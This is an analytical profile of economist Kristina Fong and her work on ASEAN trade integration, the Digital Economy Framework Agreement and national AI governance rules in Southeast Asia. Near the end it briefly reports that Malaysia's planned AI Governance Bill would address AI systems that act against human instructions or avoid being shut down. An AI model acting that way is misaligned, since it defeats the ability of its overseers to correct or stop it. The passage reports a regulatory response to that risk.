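# Kristina Fong Siew Leng: economist of ASEAN integration, the digital economy and AI governance

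## Who is Kristina Fong, and what did she do before joining ISEAS?

Kristina Fong Siew Leng is an economist who writes about trade, digital policy and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in Southeast Asia. She works at the ASEAN Studies Centre of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. Before joining in June 2023, she worked in financial services and at the World Bank. Her first paper on AI governance came out two months after she arrived. In *From Paper to Practice* (2024), she examined Southeast Asia's voluntary guidance on AI, four months after the region's digital ministers endorsed it. Her work on AI is interesting largely because of her training as an economist, which leads her to ask what a rule would cost a small company and whether a country has enough skilled people to put it into practice.

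The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a bloc of eleven states: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and, since 2025, Timor-Leste. It was founded in 1967 and has no common legislature. The European Union can pass an AI law that binds all its members, but ASEAN's governments have to negotiate joint policies and then carry them out at home, with very different budgets and regulators.

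ISEAS has studied Southeast Asia's politics, security and economics since 1968, for most of that time under the name Institute of Southeast Asian Studies. It describes itself as autonomous, and its press has published more than 2,000 books and journals. Its ASEAN Studies Centre follows ASEAN itself, including its summits, agreements and economic plans. The centre also runs the annual State of Southeast Asia opinion survey, and its researchers write for Fulcrum, the institute's commentary site.

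Fong's profile at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute lists two economics degrees, a BSc from the London School of Economics and a master's from the University of Malaya in Kuala Lumpur, but gives no dates for them. The only detail it gives about her career before 2023 is that she worked as an economist and public policy specialist in the private sector and in multilateral organisations.

### Forecasting at a credit-rating agency

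*From Paper to Practice* says in its author's note that Fong worked in financial services but doesn't name a firm. A likely employer is RAM Ratings, a Malaysian credit-rating agency where an economist called Kristina Fong was head of research from November 2016 or earlier until at least December 2018. The name, profession and country fit, and a rating agency belongs to financial services. But no published profile of Fong mentions RAM, and RAM used only the short form of the name, so the identification is only probable.

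Credit-rating agencies publish opinions, chiefly for bond buyers, on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower normally pays for the rating, as RAM Ratings (2018) stated in its releases. RAM's parent company says in its Jobstreet profile that the business dates to 1990 and was Malaysia's first credit-rating agency. As RAM's head of research, Fong covered the economy in which these borrowers operated. She published a yearly outlook for growth, investment, trade, interest rates and the currency, and commented on new inflation figures for the press.

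RAM Ratings' *Economic Outlook 2017* (2016), which lists Fong first of two analysts, is a fair example of the method. The analysts used one index to measure the momentum of a series such as retail sales, and a second to measure how widely the movement had spread across its components. Sales of everyday goods grew broadly in 2016, while sales of durable goods stayed weak. The analysts concluded that Malaysian households were still buying what they needed but putting off other purchases. Loan applications suggested that companies were cautious too. After the central bank cut its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in July 2016, consumers applied for somewhat more credit, but businesses did not.

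The same outlook has a passage on supply chains that resembles Fong's later work. The analysts used data on where the value in an export originates to argue that China had become a conduit for Malaysian electronics. Malaysian firms sold intermediate goods to China, and China's own exports to America and Europe surged. A slower Chinese economy was therefore less threatening to Malaysia than it seemed, provided that demand in the rest of the world held up. Donald Trump had just been elected and was hostile to trade deals, so the analysts looked to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement then under negotiation in Asia, as a partial substitute for the American market.

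In December 2018, for example, RAM forecast that consumer prices in Malaysia would rise by 2.7 per cent in 2019, after 1.0 per cent in 2018. According to The Star's *Headline inflation to rise to 2.7% in 2019* (2018), the agency had three reasons. The government planned to replace its general fuel subsidy with a targeted one. A new sales and service tax was still working its way into prices. The government had also set the previous consumption tax at zero for three months of 2018, so prices in the same months of 2019 would look high by comparison.

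The main uncertainty in the forecast was the price of oil. Fong estimated that every US$5 change in the average price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, would move Malaysian inflation in 2019 by about 0.3 percentage points. If Brent averaged US$10 less than RAM had assumed, the inflation forecast would fall from 2.7 to about 2.1 per cent. The estimate excluded second-round effects, such as hauliers passing on higher diesel costs to shops, which then pass them on to customers. A bond investor who disagreed with RAM's oil price assumption could use the estimate to adjust the forecast without rebuilding the model.

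Malaysia's Department of Statistics put 2019 inflation at 0.7 per cent, two percentage points below the forecast. Oil prices can hardly explain a miss of that size, because by Fong's own rule Brent would have had to average about US$33 a barrel less than RAM assumed. The forecast also depended on the new fuel subsidy, due in the second quarter of 2019, and RAM had warned that few details of the scheme were available.

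Forecasts for other years were also wrong. The 2016 outlook put inflation for 2017 at 3.0 per cent, but the actual rate was 3.7. In April 2018, according to The Star's *RAM Ratings expects inflation to climb to 1.6% in March* (2018), the agency forecast 2.5 per cent for that year. By November it had cut the figure to 1.0, after the government suspended the consumption tax and brought back fuel subsidies. These errors suggest that Malaysian inflation depended heavily on ministers' decisions about petrol and tax, which no economic model could predict. They ran in both directions, so they do not suggest a systematic bias.

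### The World Bank in Kuala Lumpur

There is a gap in the record after December 2018. Fong next appears in the staff list of the World Bank's *Annual Report Financial Year 2022* (2022), which covers the Bank's Malaysia office from July 2021 to June 2022. The list gives her full name, so her identity is not in doubt here. She was a Private Sector Specialist in the finance, competitiveness and innovation team. Neither the Bank nor ISEAS gives her start date.

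The office, which the Bank calls a hub, does research and advisory work for the Malaysian government and draws lessons from Malaysia for other countries. Fong's team worked on company productivity. During the pandemic, it ran four rounds of a survey asking firms how they were coping and gave the results to the finance ministry and the state planning unit while they were designing relief measures. Fong co-wrote two studies from this period with Smita Kuriakose, a senior economist at the hub and the lead author of both.

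In the earlier one, *Malaysia – Assessment of the Start-Up Financing Ecosystem* (2022), Kuriakose, Fong and colleagues examine where in a start-up's early life funding runs short and which policies might help. They argue that public money at the riskiest stage can "crowd in" private money, because investors who would not invest first will follow once a government-backed fund has taken part of the risk. They point to Estonia and Finland, where state-sponsored venture capital funds had this effect. They also discuss two newer channels that the Malaysian government wanted to encourage, peer-to-peer lending and equity crowdfunding. These let many small investors lend to a company or buy shares in it through an online platform.

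According to the World Bank, the team found gaps at the ideation stage, when a company is little more than a plan, and in the first formal investment rounds that follow. It tested its proposals on private firms and then on the finance ministry, the central bank, the Securities Commission and other public bodies, and revised them to balance effective regulation against room for business. A minister and the Bank's regional vice-president launched the study and two others, on innovation and small firms, before an online audience of nearly 400 on 24 March 2022. The Bank planned to help the Securities Commission put the recommendations into effect the following year, but that plan is weak evidence that the study changed how Malaysian start-ups raise money.

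The second study is closer to Fong's later work. She and five co-authors asked how far Malaysia's small and medium-sized enterprises had moved online, after the pandemic pushed many to do so quickly, and what kept them from going further. Such enterprises make up more than 97 per cent of Malaysian firms, according to remarks by the economy minister, Mustapa Mohamed, in *Building a robust digital economy* (2022), a news report republished by the country's investment authority, MIDA. They produced 38 per cent of national output, a share the government wanted to raise to 45 per cent.

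The World Bank's *Digitalizing SMEs to Boost Competitiveness* (2022) has three parts. The first measures how far small firms in traditional sectors use digital tools and platforms, and what prevents them from using more. The second maps the government's support programmes, drawing on a survey of the institutions that run them. The third assesses the laws that govern digital markets. In March and April 2022 the team presented its draft findings at two sessions with private companies and two with public bodies, all organised with MyDIGITAL, the government unit in charge of the national digital plan.

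Small firms had been keen to adopt digital technology, but used it mainly to deal with customers, for instance through social media. Few used the more complex tools that raise productivity or handled transactions digitally from start to finish. A small shop with a Facebook page and paper accounts still has much the same costs as before. Large companies had also been able to invest in supply-chain management and production planning, the Bank's country director, Ndiame Diop, told the national news agency, Bernama, at the launch in October 2022. The Bank attributed the difference to a shortage of skills, information and finance, and to problems in markets and regulation, and warned of a growing digital divide between firms.

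The World Bank found that support programmes suffered more from a lack of coordination than from a lack of effort. Programmes risked overlapping, and agencies seldom checked whether they worked. The Bank recommended closer coordination between agencies, published data on results, simpler applications and better information for firms about what they could apply for. It also recommended that programmes take more account of differences between regions.

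The recommendations on law matter most for Fong's later work. The team called for stronger rules on personal data and cybersecurity, so that people would trust online transactions, and for updated rules on competition and gig work. It also asked regulators to adapt their requirements to smaller enterprises, since a heavy burden could stifle innovation. Data-protection laws give customers confidence, but small firms have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of compliance. Fong has returned to this problem in writing about AI.

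Mustapa accepted much of this at the launch. He acknowledged the overlaps and the sparse evaluation, and said that the government had already begun to act on some of the recommendations and that stronger protection of personal data was on the way. The Bank reported that the findings had informed the national digital plan. Both had a stake in saying so, since the government had helped to organise the consultations and the Bank was describing its own work. But Mustapa had probably read the study, since he repeated its criticisms of his own programmes in public. It is impossible to tell how much of the credit belongs to Fong, because the six authors signed the study jointly and did not say who wrote which chapter.

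### The move to ISEAS

Fong joined the ASEAN Studies Centre in June 2023 as Lead Researcher for Economic Affairs. According to her profile at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, she aims to focus on digital policy and development finance, building on her research at the World Bank. The move widened her field from one country to a region. She also now writes for the public, after working directly at the Bank with the ministries that would use the results.

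The profile lists four current projects: digitalisation in ASEAN, cross-border financial technology, regional supply chains, and what ASEAN should do if tension between the United States and China forces it to choose a side. Neither these projects nor her stated aims include AI, although she was writing about it within weeks of her arrival. Much of her other work is about trade and the rules for digital commerce, including ASEAN's planned common rulebook, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement.

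The institute's profile still lists Fong as Lead Researcher, as *From Paper to Practice* did in June 2024. Fulcrum now lists her as a Fellow, but neither site gives a date for the change. Fulcrum also lists 25 articles by her. The most recent are mostly about ASEAN's economic position: what Canada could offer the region, how businesses see the rivalry between the great powers, and whether closer integration could protect member states from that rivalry.

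## What does she argue about ASEAN's economic integration and digital economy?

Most of Fong's articles on ASEAN's economy are about agreements that its members have signed or hope to sign, and whether the poorer members could carry them out. The largest of these agreements is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a binding treaty on digital trade.

### The digital economy agreement

Businesses that sell online across Southeast Asia still face different rules in each country, according to Euronews' *ASEAN signs deal to ease digital trade across Southeast Asia* (2026). One government may require companies to keep customer data on local servers, while another still requires paper customs forms. DEFA is meant to make such rules compatible. The OECD's *Digital Trade Review of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* lists the negotiators' nine priorities: electronic trade documents,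 cross-border e-commerce, digital payments, digital identity, data flows and privacy, cybersecurity, emerging topics such as AI, the movement of skilled digital workers, and competition.

Fong assessed the plan in Fulcrum's *The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* in November 2023, two months after the talks began. ASEAN, which then had ten members, wanted to finish by the end of 2025, which she thought "could be a tall order". Singapore had needed five months to reach a digital agreement with Australia and 18 months to reach one with South Korea. She thought the time ten countries would need depended on how similar their laws on personal data and cybersecurity already were, how many subjects the agreement covered and how closely they wanted to align their standards. A government might also refuse to give up a rule such as data localisation, which requires companies to store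 data inside the country.

She was also concerned about the gap between the most and least prepared members. Singapore and Malaysia scored above the regional average on an ASEAN index of digital readiness, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar scored below it. She proposed helping governments that had fallen behind and giving them a phase-in period before they had to comply in full. She was still fairly optimistic, partly because ASEAN had opened the talks two years earlier than planned.

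Her doubt about the timing was justified, but only narrowly. Ministers announced a "substantial conclusion" in October 2025, within the deadline, but a Philippine trade official later told BusinessWorld that delegates were still negotiating several articles. The negotiations finished in late May 2026, nearly 33 months after they started. Ministers from all eleven members signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026.

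It is harder to say whether she got her phase-in period. In its *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), ASEAN had already promised a "structurally flexible" agreement that took account of members' readiness, so she was supporting the official approach more than changing it. At the signing, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that countries that are ready can go ahead with an initiative, such as sharing data in one sector, and others can join later (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). This is looser than the phase-in she proposed, which would give Laos some extra years before it had to comply. Laos could apparently stay out of some initiatives for as long as it liked under the arrangement Gan described.

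### Safeguards and openness

ISEAS's *Making the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) a Reality* (2024) summarises a public discussion of the agreement that Fong moderated in February 2024. Hadri Sopri of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services wanted DEFA to discourage data localisation. Maria Monica Wihardja, an economist at ISEAS, pointed out that only half of the region's countries had passed data-protection laws and that most lacked rigorous cybersecurity rules. An audience member asked what a middle ground would look like.

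Fong in effect gave her answer later that year in *The DEFA Treads a Fine Line to be Successful*. The article begins with trade in services that companies deliver digitally, such as consulting, accounting and software. Southeast Asia's trade in these services was US$473.8 billion in 2022. Singapore accounted for 72.1 per cent of the exports and 62.8 per cent of the imports.

She then turned to an OECD index of restrictions on this trade, where a higher score means more restrictions. Laos scored 0.499, Cambodia 0.405 and Indonesia 0.307, mostly because of limits on moving data abroad. Fong argued against simply removing the limits, because the index counts very different things as restrictions. A law that protects confidential information raises a country's score, although its purpose may be sensible. A lack of interim legal measures to protect intellectual property also raises the score,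 although it may only show that a regulator is inexperienced. She argued that a country with weak enforcement could do itself more harm than good by opening up completely.

She cited Singapore as evidence for a middle ground, because it is more restrictive than some countries in the comparison but trades far more than they do. It also ranks well ahead of its neighbours on education, contract enforcement and internet speed. She concluded that the kind of restriction matters as well as the number, and that the right level can differ between countries, depending on what their regulators can manage.

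The warning about the index is convincing. The case for moderate restrictions is weaker because it rests on one unusual country. Singapore is a rich city-state and financial centre, and might export just as many digital services with fewer or more restrictions. Fong also did not say which limits on data in Laos or Indonesia are real safeguards and which merely protect local companies. A negotiator would need to know the difference, since any government can call its data rules a safeguard.

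### What ministers signed, and what it could be worth

DEFA covers AI, digital trade, data flows, payments and cybersecurity. The treaty as a whole is binding, but its provisions on AI probably are not. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, wrote before the signing that these provisions set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice without creating obligations. That would match the original priority of cooperation on AI standards and regulation. Outsiders could not yet check this when the ministers signed. On 15 November the text was still missing from the Singapore government's page on the agreement, as 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026) reported from Taiwan.

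According to Singapore's trade ministry, the agreement will enter into force 180 days after the signing, in mid-May 2027, and replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. Some members must approve it at home first, including the Philippines, which must ratify it. It is unclear from the published accounts what happens if a country misses the date.

The OECD didn't have the agreement's text either when it estimated the effect on trade, so its economists drew up three hypothetical versions. They scored each version on an index of 28 kinds of digital trade commitment and calculated how much it would raise ASEAN members' existing scores. They then applied the statistical relationship between such scores and trade flows to those increases.

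| Version | Model for the commitments | Commitment on AI | Rise in trade within ASEAN | Rise in ASEAN's total trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Digital chapter of the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement | None | 13% | 2.8% |
| Deep | Digital agreement between Britain and Singapore | Non-binding | 16% | 3.3% |
| Extensive | Binding commitments in all 28 areas | Binding | 20% | 4.2% |

The OECD does not expect any country to manage the extensive version at present, so the realistic range is 13 to 16 per cent. Even that is probably high. The economists left out knock-on effects between trading partners, which would tend to reduce the gains, although they also left out productivity improvements that could add to them.

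The OECD concluded that a deeper agreement is better. The same estimates also give some support to Fong, who wrote in 2024 that DEFA's success might depend more on the balance between trade and safeguards than on its level of ambition. The shallow version brings most of the estimated gain, and the deep version adds only three percentage points. The estimates also assume that every member does everything it has promised, which Fong doubted. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are among the countries that have the most to gain in proportion to their trade, and among those that would find it hardest to comply.

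Both of Fong's articles repeat the better-known projection that DEFA could lift the region's digital economy to US$2 trillion by 2030, about double what it would otherwise be. This figure deserves less trust. A report by Google, Temasek and Bain, which Cepeda cites, puts the digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and does not expect it to pass US$1 trillion until about 2035. The two projections may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is very large for a target only four years away.

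### Making goods trade easier

Fong made a similar case about ordinary goods after the United States imposed sweeping tariffs in April 2025 and ASEAN's governments looked for other markets, including each other's. In *Enhancing ASEAN’s Intra-Regional Trade Need Not Require Bells and Whistles* (2025), she argued that they should make their existing agreements work before designing new ones. Trade between members had stayed at about 21.8 per cent of their total trade for five years. Estimates suggested that companies used the region's free trade agreements less than half the time they could, so many exporters were paying tariffs they could have avoided.

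She saw two possible reasons. One was non-tariff barriers, such as import quotas or product standards that require a special certificate. These are hard to remove because they often protect a powerful industry or, in the case of food standards, touch on local sensitivities. The other, which she concentrated on, was inefficiency at the border. On the OECD's indicators of how smoothly countries handle trade, most ASEAN members fell short of best practice in consulting traders, in fees and in paperwork. They differed most in automation, where Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam did fairly well and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar lagged. Those last three countries also have the region's slowest broadband, so a new customs system would need better connections and people who could run it.

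She proposed modest measures, which were to tell companies more about the rules, ask their opinion, cut fees and unnecessary documents, and automate the rest. These measures are cheap and hard to object to. She acknowledged that they were not new, since ASEAN's economic plan to 2025 already included a similar programme, which members had carried out unevenly. She did not explain why members would do better this time, except that the tariffs might push them to act.

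In *How to build regional resilience in a fragmented world*, published the following summer by the Malaysian think tank ISIS Malaysia, Singh (2026) found that the share of trade within ASEAN had fallen from 24 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent in 2024, below what governments had hoped for. This fall is a bigger problem for Fong's argument than a standstill would be, because it happened while the mechanisms she wants to improve were in place. She could reply that companies never made full use of them. But if quotas and product standards explain much of the low use, quicker customs clearance would not remove the larger obstacle.

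Some economists think the obstacles to trade within ASEAN lie outside customs and tariffs. Azizi (2025), in *Increasing Intra-ASEAN Trade (Part 1)*, pointed out that the region's internal tariffs are already near zero. Azizi argued that trade follows production, and that the region has too few large assembly plants to buy parts from neighbouring countries. A Cambodian component maker with no assembler nearby gains little from faster border clearance. By 2026 Fong's own writing had moved some way towards this view.

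### Who has economic influence?

In the 2024 edition of her centre's State of Southeast Asia survey, 59.5 per cent of respondents named China as the power with the most economic influence in the region, and 14.3 per cent named the United States, as Seasia's *China or the US* (2024) reported. Yet American companies invested US$20.2 billion in Southeast Asia in 2022, against US$5.4 billion from China. Fong examined this puzzle in *The curious case of sluggish US economic influence perceptions in ASEAN* (2024), and the investment figures come from the summary in Eurasia Review's reprint of that paper.

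Part of her explanation is that Chinese money is easier to see, for instance in infrastructure projects. RSIS (2024), a paper from another Singapore research institute, rejected both visibility and trade volume as satisfactory explanations and instead examined whether the United States was a reliable partner. Both ideas are plausible, and a survey that asks people only whom they consider influential doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between them.

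The centre carried out the 2026 survey between 5 January and 20 February, before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran (CGTN, 2026). In Fulcrum's *Amid the Geostrategic Uncertainties, Firms Need the Reassurance of Business Continuity*, Fong analysed the answers of private-sector respondents, who made up 42.9 per cent of the sample. They still ranked China first for influence, with 52.5 per cent, followed by the United States with 16.9 per cent, up from the previous year. Yet they were more worried than the general sample about growing American economic influence, and less worried about China's.

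Fong interpreted this as a sign that influence can be unwelcome. She thought more companies named the United States as influential because a year of tariff threats had shown them how much a decision in Washington could cost them. This is a sensible caution against treating the survey as a measure of popularity, but it remains her inference, since the figures she reported do not include respondents' reasons.

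Businesses were also more concerned than other respondents about events that interrupt production, such as the border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand, which had driven large numbers of Cambodian workers out of Thai farms, factories and building sites. When the survey asked how ASEAN should respond to protectionism, 42.8 per cent of business respondents chose faster regional integration. Fong emphasised this preference, but the figure for all respondents was 42.2 per cent. Business respondents are part of that total, but even after accounting for this, they differ from everyone else by only about one percentage point. The result is better evidence that integration is popular in general than that businesses particularly favour it.

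### Integration as a hedge

In *Rethinking Economic Integration as a Strategic Hedge* (2026), Fong noted that respondents to the 2021 survey had preferred working with like-minded partners outside ASEAN. Five years later, integration among the members came first, and outside partners came second with 30.0 per cent. She asked whether integration could work as a hedge, meaning protection against a possible danger. If ASEAN countries bought more from each other and built more of their products together, a tariff or a threat from a great power would hurt them less.

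The trade figures were discouraging. Over ten years, trade had become less concentrated within the region, while ties with China and the United States had strengthened. ASEAN countries sent 31.8 per cent of their most technologically advanced exports to Asian countries outside the bloc, which have richer customers and more sophisticated manufacturers. Trade within ASEAN was relatively more important for simpler goods. Ng, Andhare and colleagues (2026), in *ASEAN at a Crossroads*, likewise found that the share of trade within the region had hardly changed in two decades and was well below the European Union's.

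Fong treated smoother customs procedures as only part of the task. ASEAN members would also need higher incomes to buy each other's better products, and the skills and technology to make them. She compared countries on productive capacity, which includes education, institutions and the strength of private business, and on their readiness to use new technology. Singapore led on both, while Laos and Timor-Leste were among the weakest on both. Myanmar was also near the bottom on capacity, as was Cambodia on readiness. The widest gap in productive capacity was in institutions, so she called for better enforcement of regulations as well as more training.

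In her articles on DEFA and on customs, she starts from the unequal capacities of ASEAN's members and proposes commitments that the weakest could keep: a phase-in period, safeguards that suit each country's regulators, and simpler forms. The work on American influence has little to do with this, although she ends her article on the business survey by warning that regional agreements depend on enforcement within each country. In the hedge article, she starts from the same inequality but makes a far more demanding proposal, that governments close the gaps instead of working around them. She concedes that this would take political will and money, but does not estimate how much money or time. Institutions and skills usually take many years to build, so a hedge of this kind would do little about the tariffs that had made integration seem urgent.

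## How did she come to write about AI governance, and what has she found in national rules?

Fong does not say why she turned to AI, either in her profile or in her first paper on the subject. But AI fits easily into digital policy, which she had worked on at the World Bank and meant to pursue at ISEAS. Events may explain the timing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, ASEAN agreed in February 2023 to write a guide on AI, and the European Union was close to passing its AI Act by the time she joined ISEAS that June.

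In *ASEAN's New Dilemma*, published on 7 August 2023, Fong approached AI much as she approaches digital trade, as a service that people in one country buy or use from another.

### Why weak safeguards matter

Fong began by looking at who was using ChatGPT. In May 2023 Indonesia accounted for 4.7 per cent of visits worldwide, the fourth-largest share after the United States, Japan and India. Yet the country had 4.5 fixed broadband subscriptions for every 100 people, against a world average of 16.9. Digital services made up 61.8 per cent of the services Indonesia imported, the highest share in ASEAN. She concluded that AI could spread quickly in countries with little digital infrastructure, and that those with weak institutions and few safeguards would be exposed to its risks.

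The ChatGPT figure is poor evidence of how common the chatbot was in Indonesia, because the country has the world's fourth-largest population. Visits per person would have been a better measure. Laos and Myanmar, whose safeguards were among the weakest, had no access to ChatGPT. But the argument doesn't depend on the figure, since a fraudster abroad can send a deepfake to someone in Myanmar even if people there can't use the tool that made it.

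The EU's data-protection regulation already affected Asian companies that did business in Europe, and Fong thought the AI Act could too.

Six of ASEAN's ten members at the time had a national AI strategy: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. She found that all six strategies aimed to use AI for economic growth, train people to work with it, and set up ethical and governance frameworks. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had only general plans for the digital economy, and only Cambodia's mentioned AI.

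### The regulatory building blocks

Fong then looked at whether each country had the ordinary laws that an AI policy depends on. She listed four, which she called regulatory building blocks: data protection, cybersecurity, intellectual property and consumer protection. If a company trains a model on stolen medical records, for example, a government with a data-protection law can act without waiting for an AI law.

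Four countries had gaps in their laws. Brunei was still preparing a data-protection order, Cambodia a cybercrime law, and Laos consumer rules for online shopping. Myanmar had no law on data protection or cybersecurity. Even the countries with all four types of law had done little about AI-generated fakes. Fong wanted governments to address such fakes but warned that people might see enforcement as oppressive, citing Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act of 2018, which lasted about a year.

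Her table sometimes gave countries credit for limited provisions. Under data protection, it listed a single article of Cambodia's 2019 law on electronic commerce. In 2026 she listed Cambodia among the countries without a data-protection law. Cambodia had not repealed anything in between, so she seems to have applied a stricter test, and readers can't tell from the two papers whether Cambodia made progress.

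### What she expected from ASEAN

Because ASEAN has no legislature, Fong expected it to issue a guide to best practices rather than a law, probably in early 2024. The digital ministers endorsed a voluntary guide that February, as she had predicted, though the forecast was fairly safe because ASEAN had already agreed to write a guide and officials were aiming for that meeting. The region was still working in the same way in 2026. Vietnam has a binding AI law of its own, but that August its deputy prime minister asked ASEAN for principles on the use of AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles* (2026).

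She had also suggested that the guide could give members a timeline for passing the missing laws. That was a lot to expect of the guide, which, as Fong wrote the following year, mainly advises organisations and gives governments a secondary role. Brunei issued its data-protection order in 2025, but Myanmar still had no such law in early 2026.

### Strategies and rules

In her 2024 study of the guide, Fong grouped the same ten countries differently than she had in 2023. She had first counted AI strategies, which are mostly plans for research, skills and industry, but now counted AI governance policies, which set out how companies or users should behave. Vietnam and the Philippines had strategies but had only mentioned governance in their plans, so they moved down to the middle group with Cambodia and Myanmar. The leading group shrank from six countries to four, although no country had abandoned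 a strategy or policy.

Her next survey, *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, appeared in Fulcrum and was adapted from a paper that ISEAS published on 23 February 2026. The table combines her findings from the three years.

| Country | AI strategy, August 2023 | AI governance policy, June 2024 | Position, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | No | None | Voluntary guide and data-protection order, both from 2025 |
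| Cambodia | No | Mentioned in a plan | Developing a strategy; no data-protection law |
| Indonesia | Yes | Voluntary guidelines for businesses | Presidential regulation expected |
| Laos | No | None | Developing a strategy; law covers electronic data only |
| Malaysia | Yes | Guidance for several groups, including users | Voluntary framework |
| Myanmar | No | Mentioned in a plan | Developing a strategy; no data-protection law |
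| Philippines | Yes | Mentioned in a plan | Not discussed separately |
| Singapore | Yes | Voluntary guidelines for organisations | Voluntary framework and testing toolkit |
| Thailand | Draft | Attempts at mandatory standards | Draft law under revision |
| Timor-Leste | Not yet a member | Not yet a member | No AI plan; no data-protection law |
| Vietnam | Yes | Mentioned in a plan | AI law passed, due to take effect in March |

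Brunei had moved furthest among the countries that started with nothing, and its officials cited ASEAN's guide as an important source for their own guide. However, the Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act* lists Brunei among the countries that still have no national AI strategy. It also lists Myanmar, which Fong describes as developing one.

She considers the lack of data-protection laws in Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste more pressing than the lack of AI strategies, and adds that cybersecurity enforcement is weak. Only about 34 per cent of people in Timor-Leste used the internet in 2023, so she thinks the country needs to improve its basic digital services before planning for AI. In *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) drew on six round-table discussions and also found poor cybersecurity and limited capacity across the region. Their findings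 make Fong's diagnosis more credible because they draw on different evidence from the published laws and statistics she mainly used.

### Vietnam's law and the European model

Vietnam passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It was the first comprehensive AI law in force in Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). Like the EU's AI Act, it is risk-based, so a company's duties grow with the harm its system could do.

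The National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides AI systems into three risk classes. A high-risk system could do significant damage to people's lives, health or rights, or to public interests or national security. A medium-risk system could mislead or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk. The company that puts a system on the market classifies it and must report any medium- or high-risk system to the Ministry of Science and Technology. High-risk systems need an assessment before use, and officials inspect them periodically. The main duty for medium-risk systems is transparency. Officials check low-risk systems mainly after an incident or complaint.

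Fong points out that the EU treats prohibited systems as the top class on its risk scale, "unacceptable risk", whereas Vietnam classifies only lawful ones. She is right, though the draft that the science minister presented to the assembly on 21 November 2025 still had four levels, including an unacceptable one, according to VietNamNet. The difference matters little in practice because the final law bans certain uses in a separate article. For instance, companies may not build systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people to cause harm.

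She also writes that the EU classifies systems by their use and Vietnam by their impact. This overstates the difference, because the Vietnamese criteria begin with impact but also include the sector where a system is used and its number of users. In July 2026 Vietnam's government listed 46 high-risk systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of ’high-risk’ AI systems* (2026). That brings its method closer to that of the EU, whose act also lists high-risk uses.

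Fong emphasises that Vietnam's government adapted foreign models to its own priorities and institutions when it wrote the law, and that it looked to South Korea and Japan for ways to encourage innovation. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, concluded that Vietnam took much of the law from the EU's act. The risk classes support the firm's view, but Fong's reading better fits other parts of the law, such as the chapters on national computing infrastructure and a state fund for AI development. The law also subsidises assessments for small firms and start-ups and gives them free templates and advice, which would reduce the compliance costs that concern her.

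She wrote that the law would take effect in phases over four years, but its text gives companies far less time. Systems already in use before March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance, so the last of these deadlines falls in September 2027. Newer systems have no grace period. However, Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reported in October that developers of Vietnamese generative AI can test a system under legal protection if it meets certain conditions.

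### Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia

Thailand began drafting an AI law in 2023 and then made little progress for two years. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency, which is drafting the law, explained that the first version had used the EU's AI Act as a template and needed adapting to Thai conditions. Under the revised proposal, each sector's regulator would decide which uses of AI count as high-risk. A financial regulator, for example, would decide whether a bank's credit-scoring system was high-risk.

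Fong explains the reasoning behind this approach. Sector regulators know their own industries, and classifying a harmless system as high-risk brings needless costs and may discourage useful business. The drawback is that every regulator needs to understand AI. A health regulator's knowledge of hospitals is of limited help if nobody there can evaluate a diagnostic model. Two regulators could also classify very similar systems differently.

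In February 2026 the Thai agency was revising its draft principles after a public consultation, with no clear date for a law. Indonesia was also leaving details to sectors such as finance, education and health care, under a softer national framework. Fong expected the president to sign the framework as a regulation in early 2026.

In February she grouped Malaysia with Brunei and Singapore as countries with voluntary rules, but Malaysia has since moved towards legislation. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, is preparing an AI Governance Bill, which he expects to reach parliament by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). The bill would cover both developers and the organisations that deploy their systems. High-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, The Star reported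 in October.

Gobind has since said that the bill would also address AI systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, as Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reported on 28 October. A month later he told parliament that it would set up a system for reporting AI incidents, so that the government could spot patterns and improve its safeguards. One risk he mentioned was children becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Updating safeguards regularly in this way would partly address a worry at the end of Fong's 2026 article, that AI will develop faster than governments can regulate it and that existing rules will soon be out of date.

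Fong had described an emerging regional pattern of voluntary guidance on AI, backed by binding laws on subjects such as data and cybersecurity. If Malaysia and Thailand follow Vietnam, that pattern will fit fewer of the region's large economies. Her idea of building blocks has held up better. The Star reported in June that Gobind calls the bill a preventive layer on top of existing laws, which a country would need to have in place first.

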